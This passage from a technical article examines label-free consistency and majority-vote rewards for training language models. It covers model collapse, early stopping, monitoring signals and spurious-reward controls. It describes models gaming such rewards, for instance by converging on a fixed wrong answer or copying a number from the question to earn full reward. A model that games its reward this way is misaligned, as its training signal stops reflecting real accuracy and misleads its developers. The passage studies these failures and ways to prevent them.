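- It randomly skips updates on questions where answers once competed and one now dominates. This limits further reinforcement of a wrong winner but also slows learning when the correct answer has won.

Lin and colleagues compared TTRL-Guard with ordinary TTRL and with SCOPE, which weights votes by the model's confidence at each reasoning step. These are averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

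| Model | Before training | TTRL | SCOPE | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.5% | 59.7% |

TTRL-Guard beat ordinary TTRL on all three models, but SCOPE was slightly better on Llama and almost equal on Qwen3-4B. The 54 per cent improvement on AIME 2025 in the abstract is a relative gain. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 15.6 to 24.1 per cent, or two to three more correct answers out of 30. TTRL-Guard also has about eleven thresholds and weights, which are hard to tune without labelled questions.

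### Early stopping and the Model Collapse Step

Early stopping keeps the best model from before a collapse. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 per cent of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and used it to choose the stopping point. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so the chosen model was close to its best on each. A developer can save the model every 50 steps, test each version on the labelled questions and keep the best one. The final accuracy should be measured on other questions, because the highest of many scores tends to overstate a model's accuracy.

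The number of training steps before collapse may also help a developer choose a model. He et al. define the *Model Collapse Step* as the first step of majority-vote training at which fewer than 1 per cent of rewards match those based on an answer key. Reward accuracy can fall this low because, after a collapse, nearly every rollout gets a reward of 1 for a wrong answer.

They measured the training step at which seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families collapsed, then trained each model on DAPO with ground-truth rewards. Models that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from the ground-truth training. The collapse step predicted these gains at least as well as the usual alternative, the gap between a model's accuracy with one attempt and its success rate with 256 attempts.

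Small update batches shorten the test because models collapse sooner, and the ranking of models changes little. In this setting, the seven models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. The runs used 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for ground-truth training.

The evidence for this measure has weaknesses. The collapse steps form two clusters, so much of the correlation could come from the difference between three weak models and four strong ones. The gains come from a single 30-question test. The measure is also defined by comparing rewards with an answer key, although He and colleagues describe it as label-free. A developer without a key would have to use another sign of collapse, such as a sudden jump in reward and KL divergence, and nobody has shown that such a sign predicts gains equally well.

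### Sensitivity tests and labelled questions in the reward

An invariance reward can include a question whose answer should change. If Sam ends with $570 instead of $660, the number of days he did not work rises from 6 to 7. The reward can require matching answers to the two wordings of the original problem and a different answer to the altered one:

r = 1[ans(x) = ans(x′)] × 1[ans(x) ≠ ans(x_alt)]

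A model that always answers 0 gets no reward, but one that copies the final dollar amount answers 660, 660 and 570 and gets the full reward. Requiring the answer to rise by exactly 1 prevents this, but someone must first work out how the edit changes the answer. The altered question also needs its own rollouts, which increases the amount of sampling by half.

Ni and colleagues used altered pictures in a similar way during fine-tuning. Where the original model's vote had located a target, a program recoloured that object to match the distractors, and the model voted again. They added the altered picture to the training set if the new consensus was that the target was absent. Search accuracy rose from 69.4 to 78.2 per cent after fine-tuning. Among pictures without a target, the share that the model correctly left unmarked rose from 38.8 to 57.5 per cent.

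The last safeguard is to include known answers for a small share of the training questions. If 5 per cent have known answers, a batch of 256 contains about 13 of them, and a model that starts answering 0 to everything loses reward on nearly all 13. These labels must be present from the start, because once every rollout on a labelled question ends in 0, the rollouts all receive the same reward and the question can no longer correct the model.

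Shafayat and colleagues suggest adding labelled data as future work but don't test it, so the proportion needed to prevent collapse is unknown. ConsistRoll rewards agreement only when both answers are correct, which requires a known correct answer for every question.

### What to monitor

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, recommend evaluating the feedback separately from the model. A labelled monitoring set can be used to measure the accuracy of both the model's answers and its pseudo-labels. The questions in this set must not be used in training.

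| Measure | Warning pattern | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Rises while labelled accuracy falls | The model is learning to agree on wrong answers |
| Agreement between views | Approaches 100% even on questions the model usually gets wrong | Shared mistakes or a fixed answer |
| Accuracy on labelled questions | Falls at two checks in a row | Any form of collapse |
| Diversity of answers across different questions | One answer becomes much more common than in the answer key | A fixed answer |
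| Output length | Shrinks or grows sharply without a gain in accuracy | Missing reasoning or repetitive text |
| KL divergence from the starting model | Jumps suddenly | Incoherent text before a fixed answer |

A drop in the diversity of answers across questions can give an early warning of collapse. Suppose the most common answer in the answer key to 200 questions is 2, which appears 8 times. If the model's majority answer is 0 on 30 of those questions, it has a problem even if its average accuracy has barely changed. For boxes and masks, the equivalent measure is average area, which grows if the model starts boxing whole images and shrinks if its masks become empty.

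Shorter outputs aren't always a bad sign, as TTRL's gains on easy questions showed.

### Which part of training caused the gain

Even if accuracy rises without a collapse, the consistency reward may not be the cause. Rahman and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) for the findings that random or incorrect rewards sometimes work as well as ground-truth rewards, and that methods that work on one model family often fail on another.

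This is surprising because a reward that is independent of the output should have no effect on average, since its positive and negative advantages cancel. But GRPO's clipping can leave a bias when a developer uses the same rollouts for several updates. With a clipping limit of 20 per cent, a token with probability 0.9 can never reach the upper limit of 1.08, so clipping never blocks an increase, but it does block decreases below 0.72. Random rewards can therefore make likely tokens more likely. If those tokens tend to lead to correct answers, accuracy may rise.

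Rahman and colleagues' experiments show that a large gain can require little new information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only eight mathematics problems with ground-truth rewards, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 29.7 points before the training reward levelled off at step 302. At that step, a model trained on 2,048 problems did no better on average on the mathematics tests. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the reward levelled off at step 55, after a gain of 10.8 points. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on eight non-mathematical graph puzzles raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21 points.

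They attribute the difference between model families mainly to earlier training. When they gave a Llama base model more mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning, it improved even with few examples, wrong labels or label-free rewards. Training may therefore produce large gains on a Qwen mathematics model mainly by bringing out skills it already had.

To find the cause of a gain, a developer can train the same starting model with several rewards, keeping the number of updates, the number of rollouts per update and the rule for choosing a checkpoint the same. The accuracies here are invented for illustration:

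| Training run | Reward for each rollout | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40% |
| Random reward | 0 or 1 at random | 43% |
| Format only | 1 for any readable final answer | 54% |
| Majority vote, one view | 1 for matching that view's vote | 61% |
| Augmentation alone, both views | 1 for matching the same view's vote | 64% |
| Consistency reward, both views | 1 for matching the other view's vote | 65% |
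| Ground truth, both views | 1 for matching the answer key | 71% |

The consistency reward raised accuracy by 25 points, but the format reward alone produced 14 of them. Voting added 7, the extra view 3, and comparison across views only 1. Reporting just the first and sixth rows would greatly exaggerate the method's importance.

A one-point difference may also be due to chance. Suppose the test has 500 questions, and the consistency run is right on 20 that the augmentation run gets wrong, while the reverse happens on 15. The difference is 5 questions, with a standard error of about √35, or 5.9. The 95 per cent interval runs from −1.3 to +3.3 percentage points, which includes zero. Differences between training runs add further uncertainty, so each reward needs to be tested with several random seeds.

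Ni and colleagues ran a similar control for fine-tuning on small mazes. The original model produced valid paths 72.0 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to 72.7 per cent with randomly chosen paths, 84.0 per cent with consensus paths, and 84.7 per cent with paths selected using the correct answers. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from selecting paths by consensus. A random control is less informative when the score depends on style, as it does for VISE's captions.

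The starting score also needs checking. Lin and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B scored 52.9 per cent on MATH-500 before TTRL and 89.1 per cent after it, although they class 74.4 per cent of the problems as ones the model could already solve. The low starting score may partly reflect unfinished or unreadable answers.

The controls should cover at least two model families and include problems published after the models' training data. If a test question and its answer were in the training data, even an uninformative reward might make the model more likely to produce that answer. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so its training data could not have included the AIME 2025 questions, though it may have included similar ones. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on that test from 6.4 to 15.6 per cent, a gain of about three questions, so memorised answers can't explain the whole effect. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's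 accuracy stayed at 0.

### Accuracy, consistency and robustness

Studies often describe three different results as an improvement in robustness. A model may answer more questions correctly, give matching answers more often, or remain accurate under transformations it never saw in training. These invented results show why each needs its own measurement:

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Matching answers after rewording (used in training) | Accuracy with reordered options (not used in training) |
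|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 70% | 55% |
| Run A | 60% | 95% | 55% |
| Run B | 70% | 90% | 56% |
| Run C | 70% | 90% | 68% |

Run A made the model more consistent but no more accurate. Run B made it more accurate on the original questions, but most of that gain disappeared under a new transformation that changed the order of the options. Only run C produced a gain that remained after this reordering.

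The share of questions a model gets right on both views can't replace these measurements. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly in each of two wordings, but only 50 per cent correctly in both. If training makes it succeed and fail on the same questions in each wording, the share right in both can rise to 60 per cent while accuracy on each wording stays at 60 per cent.

The new transformation should change something that the training transformation did not. After training on paraphrases, testing with another paraphraser mostly repeats the training test, while reordered options, a different answer format or a new camera angle can expose other weaknesses. Researchers also need to run the starting model on the same test. Ni and colleagues' final model found valid paths in 81 per cent of attempts on mazes larger than any in its training. This shows that the skill carries over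 to larger mazes, but measuring how much training added would require the starting model's score on them.
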